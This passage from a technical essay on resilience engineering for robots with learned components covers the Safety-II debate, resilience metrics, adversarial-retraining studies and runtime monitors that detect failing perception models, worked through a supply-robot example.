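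Paglioni and colleagues do the reverse and treat reliability as one part of resilience. Specialists in either field can define it to include the other, so definitions won't settle whether resilience engineering is a separate discipline. It would be stronger evidence if resilience specialists regularly found problems that dependability engineers miss, but neither Laprie nor Paglioni and colleagues make that comparison.

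### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson co-edited the 2006 book that launched resilience engineering, but she has since strongly criticized the direction Hollnagel took. Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, with "Safety-II", which aims for as many as possible to go right and regards people as the source of a system's flexibility. Other critics, such as Cooper (2020) in *The Emperor has no clothes*, treat Safety-II and resilience engineering as the same movement, so the dispute extends to resilience engineering as a whole.

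Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Safety-I a straw man. Hollnagel claims engineers believe that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong, but Leveson writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this. She considers Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it resembles old practices in industries that had many accidents and usually blamed the operators. She agrees that resilience, flexibility and adaptability are important, but argues that engineers must build them into the system as a whole.

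Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) argues against learning mainly from success. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning its surroundings, so counting successes doesn't show what is going wrong. A long run without accidents, such as the robot's three million clean hours, also makes people overconfident, even though it shows only that the usual procedures are safe in the conditions met so far.

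Leveson's alternative is system safety, which she traces back about 70 years in aerospace and defence. Engineers identify hazards, which are system states that can lead to unacceptable losses, and design controls to eliminate or limit them. For the supply robot, one hazard would be moving at speed without usable vision, and a control would have to prevent that whatever the cause. ISO/IEC's draft standard recommends a very similar response to lost capability, but calls it resilience. Her criticism therefore does little to undermine the engineers' version of resilience as a way of designing machines, though it does weaken the claim that it is a new discipline.

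The best case for the other side predates her paper. In *Safety II professionals*, published online in November 2019, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) contrast safety through centralised control with safety through "guided adaptability". They argue that any plan has limits in a complex and changing environment, and that organisations succeed despite those limits because responsible people adapt. In their view, safety staff should therefore both check that people follow the rules and help them adapt well. To describe current practice, they cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, most of whom checked compliance, wrote procedures and investigated accidents.

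That is decent evidence that something like Safety-I exists. But the survey covered people who manage safety within organisations, and Leveson insists that workplace safety and the safety of engineered products are almost entirely different fields and that Hollnagel confuses them. Both sides could be right about the people they know. Leveson's account of engineering is more relevant to someone designing a robot. Haavik (2021) lends her some support in *Debates and politics in safety science*, noting that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label Safety-I. Haavik also reports the criticism that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I as soon as anyone defines the limits of success.

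The practical disagreement is smaller than the tone suggests. Leveson herself says that Hollnagel's first book on the subject ends by recommending that existing practices continue alongside the study of what goes right, which she finds puzzling after 200 pages of criticism. Provan and his co-author Andrew Rae later discussed the book on their podcast, The Safety of Work, and one of them said that clearly setting out one's own principles is a stronger foundation than explaining a new approach by criticising the old one.

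Leveson and resilience engineers still disagree about whether safety should depend on people adapting. According to *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post written during a workshop that Leveson taught at MIT, Leveson thinks designers have not done their job if it does, while resilience engineers think such dependence is inevitable in complex systems. The supply robot has nobody on board to adapt, so its designers have little choice but to do as Leveson asks. But the resilience engineers' warning about incomplete plans applies more strongly to this robot than to a crewed vehicle, because a driver would cover some of the gaps.

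### Verifying the monitor and the fallback

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that resilience engineering is only verification with more parts. The supply robot depends on a monitor to notice that vision has gone and on a fallback to bring it to a safe place. Engineers write both before deployment and can get both wrong. If d is the rate at which the robot loses usable vision, m the probability that the monitor misses the loss, and b the probability that the fallback then fails, the rate of dangerous failures is

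d × [m + (1 − m) × b],

on the pessimistic view that every miss is dangerous. With one loss of vision in a thousand hours, a monitor that misses 1 per cent of them and a fallback that fails 2 per cent of the time, this comes to about one dangerous failure in 34,000 hours. Without the monitor and fallback it would be one in a thousand. The improvement is large, but it depends entirely on m and b, and nobody should believe either number without evidence.

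The monitor and the fallback both need verification, as the sceptic says, but verifying them is much easier than verifying the image model for every condition, because testers can cover the lens on purpose instead of waiting for dust. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor and fallback together fail on fewer than one occasion in a thousand, testers need n trials without a failure, where 0.999^n is at most 0.05. That is 2,995 trials, or about 300 hours at six minutes each. If the robot loses its vision no more than once in a thousand hours, this result puts the rate of dangerous failures from this cause below one in a million hours. Supporting the same figure by driving around and waiting would take three million hours.

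A simple fallback can also be checked by stronger methods than trials. An engineer can specify "cut the motors and brake to a halt within two metres" and perhaps prove that the control software does so for a given range of slopes and loads. Engineers can therefore stop adding monitors to watch other monitors once they reach a part simple enough to verify by ordinary means.

The 2,995 trials count as evidence only if covering the lens by hand resembles the ways the robot will lose its vision in use. A monitor can easily detect a black cloth, but it may miss a thin brown smear that the image model labels as track with high confidence. Matching the conditions of use matters as much here as it did for Dong and colleagues, although there are fewer conditions to reproduce. The conditions that make the robot lose its vision may also make the fallback fail. Rain that splashes mud on the lens also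 makes the wheels slip, so b may be far higher in real use than in trials on dry ground. False alarms from the monitor may also strand the robot where it is a hazard to others.

Later changes can also undo the work. *How Resilient is your computer system?* calls a system resilient only if its dependability mechanisms remain valid despite changes. By that standard, the supply robot's engineers would have to repeat the trials each time they retrain the image model.

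## Measuring the loss and recovery of performance

A pass-or-fail test of the fallback leaves out much of what a user would notice. After a tester covers the lens, two robots might both reach a stopping place, but one creeps there steadily while the other first blocks the track for a minute. Reliability models of repairable equipment cannot distinguish these robots because they have only two states, working and failed, with zero performance when failed. In *Predictive Resilience Modeling*, Silva, Hermosillo Hidalgo and colleagues describe resilience engineering as a generalisation of those models that includes intermediate levels of performance.

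### The performance curve

Engineers write P(t) for performance at time t and plot it before, during and after a disruption. *Predicting Resilience with Neural Networks* (da Mata, Silva and Fiondella, 2023) divides the curve into four stages taken from the US National Academy of Sciences. In the prepare stage, performance stays at its nominal level until the disruption at time t_h. It falls to a minimum at t_d during the absorb stage, then rises during the recover stage and settles at t_r. In the adapt stage that follows, the new level can be higher than the old one, equal to it or lower. Da Mata and colleagues think that economies and computing systems can end up higher, while a damaged power station may at best return to its original level. The supply robot has parts of both kinds, since retraining on dusty pictures might improve its image model but won't remove a scratch from the lens.

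The flat line before t_h shows nothing about how well prepared the robot is. A robot with a tested fallback and a robot with none will run at the same speed on a clear day. (Some warning signs, such as rising autocorrelation in a machine's movements, may appear before performance drops.)

Four numbers summarise a simple curve:

- depth of loss: P(t_h) − P(t_d), taking P(t_h) as the level just before the drop
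- time to recover: t_r − t_h
- recovery ratio: [P(t_r) − P(t_d)] / [P(t_h) − P(t_d)]
- area ratio: the area under the actual curve divided by the area under the expected one

Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) call the recovery ratio "recovery ability" in *RESMETRIC*, a paper on a software tool that computes such measures. They distinguish recovery ability from adaptive capacity, which is the new performance level divided by the old one.

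### Two systems with the same score

Suppose that performance is 100 until 10 seconds, when it drops to 40 and stays there until 20 seconds. It then rises in a straight line to 90 at 40 seconds and remains at 90 until the test ends at 60 seconds. The area under the curve is

10 × 100 + 10 × 40 + 20 × 65 + 20 × 90 = 4,500,

where 65 is the average height of the rising part. At a constant 100 the area would have been 6,000, so the area ratio is 0.75. The system lost 60 points and regained 50 of them, which gives a recovery ratio of 50/60, or about 0.83. Another system that runs at 75 for the whole minute has the same area ratio.

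| Measure | Falls to 40, recovers to 90 | Steady at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Area ratio, against an expected 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest performance | 40 | 75 |
| Time from the drop to a steady level | 30 s | No drop |
| Recovery ratio | 0.83 | Undefined |
| Time below a safety floor of 50 | 14 s | 0 s |

The 14 seconds run from the drop at 10 seconds to the moment at 24 seconds when the rising line passes 50.

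Whether the equal scores are a problem depends on what P measures. If P is speed, as a percentage of one metre per second, the area under its curve is the distance travelled, and both robots have travelled 45 metres after a minute. In that case, the average is what someone waiting for a delivery wants to know.

P might instead be the percentage of camera frames in which the robot detects a person ahead. Suppose that the person is in view for ten frames and that errors in different frames are independent. At 75 per cent, the robot misses the person in all ten frames with probability 0.25^10, or about one in a million. At 40 per cent, the probability is 0.6^10, or about one in 165. Real errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so both probabilities are too low. Even so, a short time at 40 per cent can be far more dangerous than a long time at 75 per cent, and the average of P over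 time does not show this.

Koenig and colleagues also note that a deep, short dip in performance and a shallow, long one can have equal areas. Their tool therefore reports the minimum performance and the time below a threshold as well. For the supply robot, it would be better to base a safety requirement on these two measures and use the area ratio to describe the quality of service.

The area ratio also depends on the time window over which it is measured. Silva and colleagues integrate only from t_h to t_r, which gives the first system a ratio of 1,700/3,000, or 0.57. Integrating over a ten-minute test in which nothing else happens raises the ratio to about 0.89. The steady system scores 0.75 in every case, so the choice of window alone can determine which system scores higher.

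### Predicting the rest of the curve

These measures need a complete curve, so an operator cannot use them ten seconds after the drop to estimate when the robot will be useful again. Silva and colleagues tried to predict the rest of the curve by fitting a standard shape to the part already observed. They borrowed "bathtub" curves, which fall, level out and rise, from reliability engineers, who use them to model failure rates. One of these curves is α/(1 + βt) + 2γt, in which the first term shrinks with time and the second grows.

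Researchers had to test a curve for the loss and recovery of performance on job losses in seven American recessions because, they explain, such data for machine learning and infrastructure are not widely shared. The curve closely fitted the recession of 1990–93, with an adjusted R² of 0.996 (a value near 1 means that the model accounts for nearly all the variation). The figure was only 0.02 for the double dip of 1980 and 0.33 for the sudden collapse of 2020. These poor fits suggest that the curve may not suit robots, because a splash of mud on a robot's lens also causes a sudden drop in performance, and a second splash causes a double dip.

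A more flexible approach, which da Mata and colleagues take from earlier work by Silva, builds the curve one step at a time:

P(i) = P(i − 1) + ΔP(i)

ΔP(i) = β₀ + Σ β_j X_j(i) + Σ β_jl X_j(i) X_l(i)

P(i) is performance in interval i. Each factor X_j measures a disruption or a repair during that interval. The last sum is over pairs of different factors and represents how one factor can change the effect of another. Engineers estimate the β coefficients from past data by regression.

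For the supply robot, X₁ might be the share of the lens that dust newly covers and X₂ the number of passes by a small wiper. Suppose the data give ΔP = −60X₁ + 5X₂ − 4X₁X₂. If dust covers half the lens and the wiper doesn't run, performance falls from 100 to 70. Two wiper passes in clean air then raise it to 80. If dust instead covers the other half of the lens during those two passes, the change is −30 + 10 − 4 = −24, and performance falls from 70 to 46. The negative interaction term means that wiping restores less performance while dust is still landing.

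The formula has no upper limit, so five more intervals of wiping in clean air would raise the robot's predicted performance from 80 to 130 per cent of normal. A more serious limitation is that the X values belong to the same interval as the prediction, so an operator must forecast the dust before forecasting the robot's performance a minute ahead. The model is more useful for comparing plans, such as two wiper passes against four in the same assumed conditions.

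Da Mata and colleagues replaced the regression with neural networks and tested them on American employment from January 2020 to November 2022, using 21 candidate factors such as workplace closures and industrial production. Their best type, a network with a memory of earlier steps, cut the prediction error 34-fold compared with the regression. The two errors are not fully comparable, because the researchers averaged the regression's error over all the data they had held back but each network's over only half of it, having used the other half to choose the network's settings. Most of the models also gave inconsistent results when the researchers changed the share of data used for training. These results give only weak support for using such networks on machines, because they come from less than three years of data on one recession.

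### An image classifier under attack

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues applied these methods to a learned component in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (2024; journal publication 2025). The fullest description of their experimental design is in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which introduces a public collection of reliability data. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They trained a network on 50,000 of the images until it reached a threshold for deployment, such as 70 per cent accuracy, and used the other 10,000 to attack it.

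The researchers used two attack methods. The Fast Gradient Sign Method calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's error, then shifts every pixel by an amount ε in whichever direction increases the error. Projected Gradient Descent takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε. The researchers drew ε at random between 0 and 1. If pixel values also run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the strongest attacks could turn a black pixel white and leave little of the original picture.

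In each round, the researchers mixed clean and altered pictures, counted the network's misclassifications and retrained it on the mixture. They repeated this many times (the DR-AIR paper gives 30 rounds as an example). The thesis behind the study, Faddi's *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (2023), describes the process as a game in which the attacks are meant to maximise failures and the retraining is meant to minimise them.

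For reliability, the team used models that software engineers apply to the discovery of bugs. The expected number of failures found by round t simplifies to

m(t) = ω × [1 − Π (1 − h(s))^g(s)], with the product taken over rounds s = 1 to t.

In the model, ω is the total number of failures that unlimited testing would reveal, and h(s) is the baseline chance of discovering any one of them in round s. The term g(s) adjusts that chance for conditions such as the strength of the attack. With ω = 1,000, h = 0.1 and g = 1, the model predicts 100 failures in the first round and 90 in the second. Doubling g raises the first-round prediction to 190. For resilience, the team used the step-by-step regression, with test accuracy as P.

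Accuracy fell at first, then recovered and exceeded its earlier level as retraining continued. Reliability models that included the attack conditions tracked the failures more accurately than models that did not. Among the resilience models, the regression with interaction terms predicted the fall and recovery best. Faddi and colleagues conclude that such models offer "rigorous quantitative assurance methods" for systems that use machine learning.

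The study shows that engineers can record a learned component's decline and repair as a curve and fit a model to it. It provides weaker support for assurance. The network recovered because people retrained it between rounds, whereas the supply robot has to cope within seconds using its existing weights. The network also met the same two kinds of attack throughout, and Faddi's thesis describes recovery from "known adversarial attacks". Learning to resist an anticipated disturbance is closer to robustness than to resilience. Since the attacks drew on one pool of 10,000 pictures, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with those pictures.

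The bug-discovery model assumes a fixed total number of bugs, ω, that testing gradually uses up. This is reasonable for a program whose bugs don't return once corrected, but less so for a network. Retraining can introduce errors on pictures that the network used to get right, and an attacker can calculate new alterations for the new weights.

A classifier's accuracy is also an imperfect measure of a robot's performance. The DR-AIR paper describes a driving-simulator experiment in which researchers injected errors into two object-detection modules and recorded when the module that locates objects failed as a result. A model that let errors in one module trigger errors in another predicted failures better than standard models without this link. The same fall in accuracy could therefore barely affect one vehicle's performance but greatly reduce another's, depending on the downstream modules.

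### Which degradations a system can survive

A performance curve describes one disruption. *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience* (Matei and Zhenirovskyv, 2026) instead measures all the degradations that a system can undergo and still meet its requirements. Each kind of degradation has a value from 0 (none) to 1 (complete failure), and the system's condition is a point in a cube with one dimension per kind. The resilience capacity is the set of points at which the system meets every requirement, and its volume is a score between 0 and 1.

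For the supply robot, d₁ could be the share of the lens that is blocked and d₂ the severity of wheel slip. Suppose the robot can hold its position on the track if either the camera is usable (d₁ ≤ 0.3) or the wheel counter is usable (d₂ ≤ 0.2). Its capacity is then 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. Without the fallback to odometry, the capacity would be 0.30, so the fallback adds 0.14. The capacity gives equal weight to every combination of d₁ and d₂, however rare, so 0.44 greatly understates how well the robot is protected on a dry site where the wheels hardly ever slip.

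Testing every point is impractical when there are many dimensions. Matei and Zhenirovskyv simulate a factory line with about 110 machines making 40 types of part, where the requirement is to meet the week's orders and each degradation is a machine's loss of speed. Checking one point means solving an optimisation problem with nearly 5,000 variables, so they check a limited number of points and train a random forest classifier to label the rest as feasible or infeasible. After each round, they choose the next point where the classifier's prediction is least certain, which tends to be near the boundary between the two. They also assume that if the line can survive a given degradation, it can survive any milder one, so each check labels many other points without further optimisation.

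A classifier that labels a survivable condition infeasible causes a needless stop. If it labels an infeasible condition survivable, the machine keeps running when it can no longer meet its requirements, which is dangerous if one of those requirements concerns safety. Recall on infeasible cases, the share of them that the classifier correctly identifies, measures how often it avoids this second error.

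The published tables give a recall on infeasible cases of 0.50 for a simpler baseline method after 1,281 checks, and 0.98 for the random forest. Both figures look wrong, because the tables seem to have swapped recall with precision, the share of cases labelled infeasible that really are. About half of the 10,834 test points were infeasible, yet the tables list 10,834 infeasible cases for the baseline and 3,602 for the forest. Those must be the numbers of points that each method labelled infeasible. If 98 per cent of the forest's 3,602 labels were correct, it caught about 3,530 of some 5,417 infeasible cases, a recall of about 65 per cent.

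On this reading, the forest misclassified 35 per cent of the infeasible conditions as survivable. With 2,561 checks the figure was 19 per cent. The baseline made almost no errors of this kind, because it accepts a condition only if a check has shown that the line can survive one at least as bad. However, after 1,281 checks it labelled every point infeasible. It therefore rejected the survivable conditions too, and its overall accuracy was 0.50, against 0.82 for the forest. The forest would suit a factory manager who can tolerate a missed order. For a robot near people, the baseline's errors are safer, though a robot that always stops is useless. An engineer could try a compromise in which the forest accepts a condition only when its estimated probability of survival is very high.

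Two other features of the method can make its results too optimistic. To save time, the check ignores that a machine can make only one type of part at once, so it sometimes passes a condition for which no workable schedule exists. The method also assumes that milder degradation is always easier to survive, which may not be true for a learned component. If the robot's monitor detects a black cloth over the lens but misses a thin smear, the smear is more dangerous, but a single successful test with the cloth would wrongly clear the smear as well.

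### Household agents in simulation

Some robots now plan with large language models, and their success rates may not show how much effort they need to recover from disturbances. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) reports a test of ten such planning methods on 400 household tasks in a simulator, with disturbances to the surroundings, the objects and the wording of instructions. The paper derives three measures from some of Woods's concepts of resilience.

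Recovery cost covers the period from when the agent first leaves its normal course until it returns. At each step, the researchers compare the agent's planning effort, movement, lost progress and risk with those of reference runs at the same stage of a task. They then divide the total excess by the work that remained when the trouble began. Instability (β) is the largest change in the agent's behaviour relative to the size of the disturbance that caused it. Stress capacity is the highest level of stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the agent still meets a minimum standard for progress, recovery cost, stability and safety.

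Among successful tasks, disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. The methods Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded about equally often, at 56.3 and 55.8 per cent, but Reflexion had a recovery cost of 57.3, compared with 11.9 for CoPAL. CoPAL also had the highest stress capacity, at 0.85, while another method, InnerMono, was the most stable.

The results also show that the new measures need to be read alongside the success rate. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, but completed only 38.5 per cent of its tasks. CycleVLA had a higher stress capacity than Reflexion, although it succeeded less than half as often. Improving one measure could also worsen another. When the researchers modified an agent to hold up better under heavy stress, the share of the work it completed rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but its recovery cost also rose, from 36.7 to 99.6.

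This improves on success rates, but it captures only part of what Woods meant by graceful extensibility, which includes finding new resources after the planned ones run out. The scores also depend partly on a language model's judgements of progress. The researchers leave the question of whether the profiles hold for physical robots to future work.

### Who chooses the measure and the baseline

Every measure so far depends on someone's decision about what counts as performance. If dust covers the supply robot's lens, and it pulls off the track and stops until a technician arrives, performance falls to zero when measured by deliveries but does not change when measured by safe behaviour. Silva and colleagues rightly call performance "domain dependent", but that does not settle which measure to use. Matei and Zhenirovskyv give that choice to the system's stakeholders. In their factory, managers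 turn orders into production targets, safety engineers supply the legal limits, and operators limit the workload.

The expected level is equally open to choice. The system that runs steadily at 75 scores 0.75 against an expected level of 100, but 1.0 if its maker sets the expected level at 75. A supplier whose contract mentions only the area ratio could therefore raise the score by promising lower performance.

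Agreeing on a lower target during a disruption, which ISO/IEC's draft standard permits, creates a further difficulty because a later surplus can offset an earlier shortfall. If users of the first system accept 60 from the tenth second onwards, the expected area falls to 4,000. The actual area of 4,500 then gives a ratio of 1.125, although the system spent 18 seconds below the agreed level. Capping performance at the target lowers the ratio to 0.93, which at least reveals the shortfall.

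Analysts also have to decide where a dip begins and ends. Koenig and colleagues compared four classifiers that identify gases in a pipe as the sensors age. One was trained on an initial set of data and never updated. Its accuracy declined over time and was below 80 per cent throughout, yet it scored best for improvement from one dip to the next. A different method of detecting dips nearly doubled that score. For a much better classifier, the same method detected only one dip, so improvement between dips could not be measured.

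Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, object that drawing boundaries by hand makes the results depend on the analyst. They trained models to label the stages in simulated failures of wireless networks, then tried the same models on a simulated airport in bad weather. The best models' errors in the overall resilience measures were below 1 per cent for the networks and between about 2 and 10 per cent for the airport. Automatic labelling makes the boundaries consistent, which helps a buyer compare two suppliers, but someone still has to decide how to label the training data. The researchers merged the adapt stage with the prepare stage because their networks always returned to their old level, and a robot that settles at 90 would need a different rule.

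Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. A claim of resilience needs at least these, plus the expected level of performance, the length of the test and the floor. The buyer can put all of these into the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen a performance curve, while neither side knows which choices would make the robot look better. Someone should also set the floor on behalf of people outside the contract, such as a walker on the track, who do not benefit from a high average delivery rate.

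## Detecting that a learned component is failing

The supply robot has no correct labels for the pictures it takes on the track, unlike the researchers who attacked an image classifier, so it cannot count its image model's mistakes and has to infer them from something it can measure. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies, including 36 blogs, white papers and other non-academic sources. They note that true labels are often unavailable in operation, so engineers use drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or predictions, as a stand-in for the model's performance.

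A monitor that checks whether inputs look unusual can raise false alarms and miss real failures. New gravel changes every picture of the track, yet the image model may still label the track correctly. If workers dig a trench beside the track and cover it with boards and the same gravel, the pictures look normal but the correct label for that ground has changed.

Some problems need no clever monitor. Naveed and colleagues list missing and corrupted data among the common faults, and a few lines of code can check that frames arrive on time and are not entirely black. For subtler problems, such as a brown smear on the lens, a monitor has four kinds of signal to work with: unusual inputs, the model's own uncertainty, disagreement with another sensor or with physics, and violation of a written specification. (A machine's control signals can also carry warning signs, which the next section covers.)

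### Unusual inputs

A monitor of this kind receives the same picture as the image model and computes how unfamiliar it is. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses an autoencoder for this, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures rebuilds them well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference between a picture and its rebuilt copy can serve as the score.

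The score has no natural scale, and a value of 31 might be high or low. Conformal anomaly detection supplies a scale by comparing the new score with those of pictures known to be ordinary:

1. Engineers train the scoring network on one set of ordinary pictures.
2. They score a second set of n ordinary pictures, the calibration set, which the network has not seen.
3. In operation, the monitor scores each new picture and computes p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one)/(n + 1).
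4. It raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen threshold.

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 raises an alarm.

*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short proof that the threshold limits the rate of false alarms. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the top ten. This holds however the engineers compute the score. Even a score drawn at random would satisfy the guarantee and detect nothing, because the guarantee doesn't limit how many failures are missed.

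Cai and Koutsoukos leave out both added 1s, which makes little difference here (p = 4/999). It matters when the new score is higher than every calibration score, because their version then gives p = 0, which no finite sample can justify. The version above never goes below 1/(n + 1), so a monitor calibrated on 99 pictures can't use a threshold stricter than 0.01.

### Why consecutive video frames break the guarantee

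The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the scores would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but video frames do not, because at 20 frames a second each nearly repeats the one before, and shuffling them would be obvious. If low sun makes one frame look strange, the next hundred will probably look strange too, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent the false alarms may come together in an unbroken five-second run. Calibration is also affected, since 999 consecutive frames cover only 50 seconds and show one stretch of track in one light. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) therefore calls the usual description of these guarantees as distribution-free "not entirely true".

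*CODiT* (2022) handles time series by scoring how a sequence departs from normal patterns over time and combining the p-values of several detectors. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They reduced each run of a two-armed robot to its highest smoothed score, so that only whole runs have to be exchangeable. But runs are scarce. They calibrated on seven, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/8, so they could not have guaranteed a false-alarm rate below 12.5 per cent of runs, and they chose 15 per cent. They acknowledge that worn hardware or a changed environment would make later runs unlike the calibration runs, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

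### Unusual pictures and wrong answers

Detecting unusual inputs, even perfectly, is not the same as detecting errors. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor on a simulated self-driving car under attacks that used lines painted on the road to steer it off course. The monitor flagged all 105 attacked runs, but only 69 ended in a crash. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, make the same point with a trained controller that balances a pole on a simulated cart. When they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, the cart's movements in many settings became very unlike those in training, yet the controller still kept the pole up.

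A learned component can also make errors on ordinary inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It distinguishes three types of monitor: those that check whether conditions are within the design limits, those that check whether the input resembles the training data, and those that check whether this particular model is likely to be wrong. The third type comes closest to what an operator wants to know, because the model can put the runway in the wrong place even when the aircraft is within its weather limits and the image looks ordinary.

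In the earlier supply robot example, the model mislabelled one dusty picture in five. A monitor that flagged every dusty picture and nothing else would catch about four-fifths of the model's errors, but four-fifths of its alarms would be for pictures the model had labelled correctly.

### The model's own uncertainty

Here the monitor's input is the model's output or internal activations. The simplest method raises an alarm when the model assigns a low probability to its most likely label. For a robot arm controlled by a trained policy (a network that chooses the arm's movements), a monitor can sample several possible actions from the policy for the same situation and measure how much they differ.

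Monitors typically miss failures in which the model is confident but wrong. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring vehicles' object detectors, notes that these networks are known to make wrong predictions with high confidence, and that a missed object may produce no detection. If the supply robot's model overlooks someone walking, the monitor has no low-confidence "person" label to examine.

A learned component's internal activations may hold information that its final output has lost. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a score of 0.84 for a monitor that reads these activations on a physical robot. Because each fit used at most 11 failures of one task or 14 of the other, the interval is wide, from 0.64 to 1.00, and the true score could be mediocre or nearly perfect.

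### Disagreement with another sensor or with physics

If the supply robot moved one metre in the last second according to its camera but 0.6 metres according to its wheel counter, at least one estimate is wrong. The monitor compares the two estimates and raises an alarm when they differ by too much. The difference alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but the robot's physical limits can help. For example, if the camera position jumps three metres in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 30 metres per second, which a robot built for walking pace can't reach.

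This check misses errors that both sources share, such as those caused by one cloud of dust in front of two cameras. It also needs a suitable second source, and the wheel counter cannot help detect people. *TRIM* notes that extra sensors solely for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production vehicles. Dario and colleagues point out that vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so an independent check on what a picture shows is hard to build.

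A monitor can also compare a prediction with what happens next. In a self-driving car, one model predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and a few seconds later the sensors show where they went. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) monitors the sequence of prediction errors. The sensor readings provide something close to a true label without a human, but only once the predicted moment arrives.

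Ward and colleagues trained a network on successful runs only to predict a robot's next camera images and joint positions. They scored new runs by either the prediction error or the network's uncertainty about its prediction. The uncertainty score worked slightly better. Over repeated splits of the data, it detected 95 per cent of failures and passed 88 per cent of ordinary runs, while an autoencoder's reconstruction error detected 46 per cent of failures. The evaluation used only nine failed runs and seven ordinary ones. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the test measures detection of dropped cables and odd movements more than detection of a learned policy's failures. Uncertainty also rose during abandoned attempts to grasp a cable, which were not failures.

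### Violation of a temporal-logic specification

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements about time, such as "always, during the next five steps, stay more than two metres from every obstacle". A monitor computes a robustness value from the system's estimated state. For this requirement, the value is the smallest distance to an obstacle over the five steps, minus two metres. A positive value means the requirement holds, and its size is the margin.

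Lin and colleagues predict the next few states so that the monitor can raise an alarm before a violation. Suppose the predicted distances for the supply robot are 3.1, 2.8, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4 metres, and the smallest leaves a margin of 0.4 metres. If the actual margin has recently been as much as 0.5 metres smaller than predicted, 0.4 metres is not enough, so the monitor raises an alarm.

They set the allowance for error by adaptive conformal prediction, which does without exchangeability by correcting itself as it runs:

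δ(t + 1) = δ(t) + γ × (δ − e(t)).

Here δ is the target error rate and γ the speed of correction. The term e(t) is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. Each such error lowers δ(t), which makes the next allowance larger. With the paper's settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the proven limit on the average error rate over T steps is 0.1 + 21/T. The paper's simulated model car ran for at most 200 steps, which gives a limit of 20.5 per cent. The limit falls to 11 per cent only after 2,100 steps. Because the limit applies to an average, errors may also cluster just after conditions change, when the robot can least tolerate them.

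In simulations with missing or noisy distance readings and extra traffic, the full method, which also retrains its predictor on new conditions, detected more impending violations than the alternatives in nearly all cases. But Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles. Like any monitor that relies on the map, theirs would miss an obstacle if dust had kept it off the map.

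Specifications can also cover slow decline. *Predicting Nonfunctional Requirement Violations in Autonomous Systems* (Fang, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula before deployment that links a requirement to measurable quantities, then extends the recent trend in those quantities to predict when the system will break the requirement. Suppose a robot must complete at least 80 per cent of its deliveries, and each delivery has two legs with the same chance of success. Each leg then needs a success rate of about 89.4 per cent. If the rate is now 95 per cent and falling by half a point a day, the monitor predicts a violation in about 11 days. The method revises its trend only after a set number of consecutive readings fall on the same side of the old line. It would suit a lens that is slowly getting scratched but not one suddenly splashed with mud, and Fang and colleagues leave the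 prediction of sudden changes to future research.

### Why most alarms can be false

Whatever signal it uses, a monitor for a rare problem will mostly raise false alarms unless its false-alarm rate is very low. Suppose that the supply robot's monitor gives a verdict every second and the image model is degraded in 1 of every 1,000 of these windows. The monitor detects 95 per cent of degraded windows and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of good ones. In 100,000 windows, or about 28 hours of driving:

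| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model degraded | 100 | 95 |
| Model working | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are correct. False alarms would make the robot slow down or stop about 36 times an hour. Catching all 100 degraded windows would still leave the share of correct alarms at about 9 per cent, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent.

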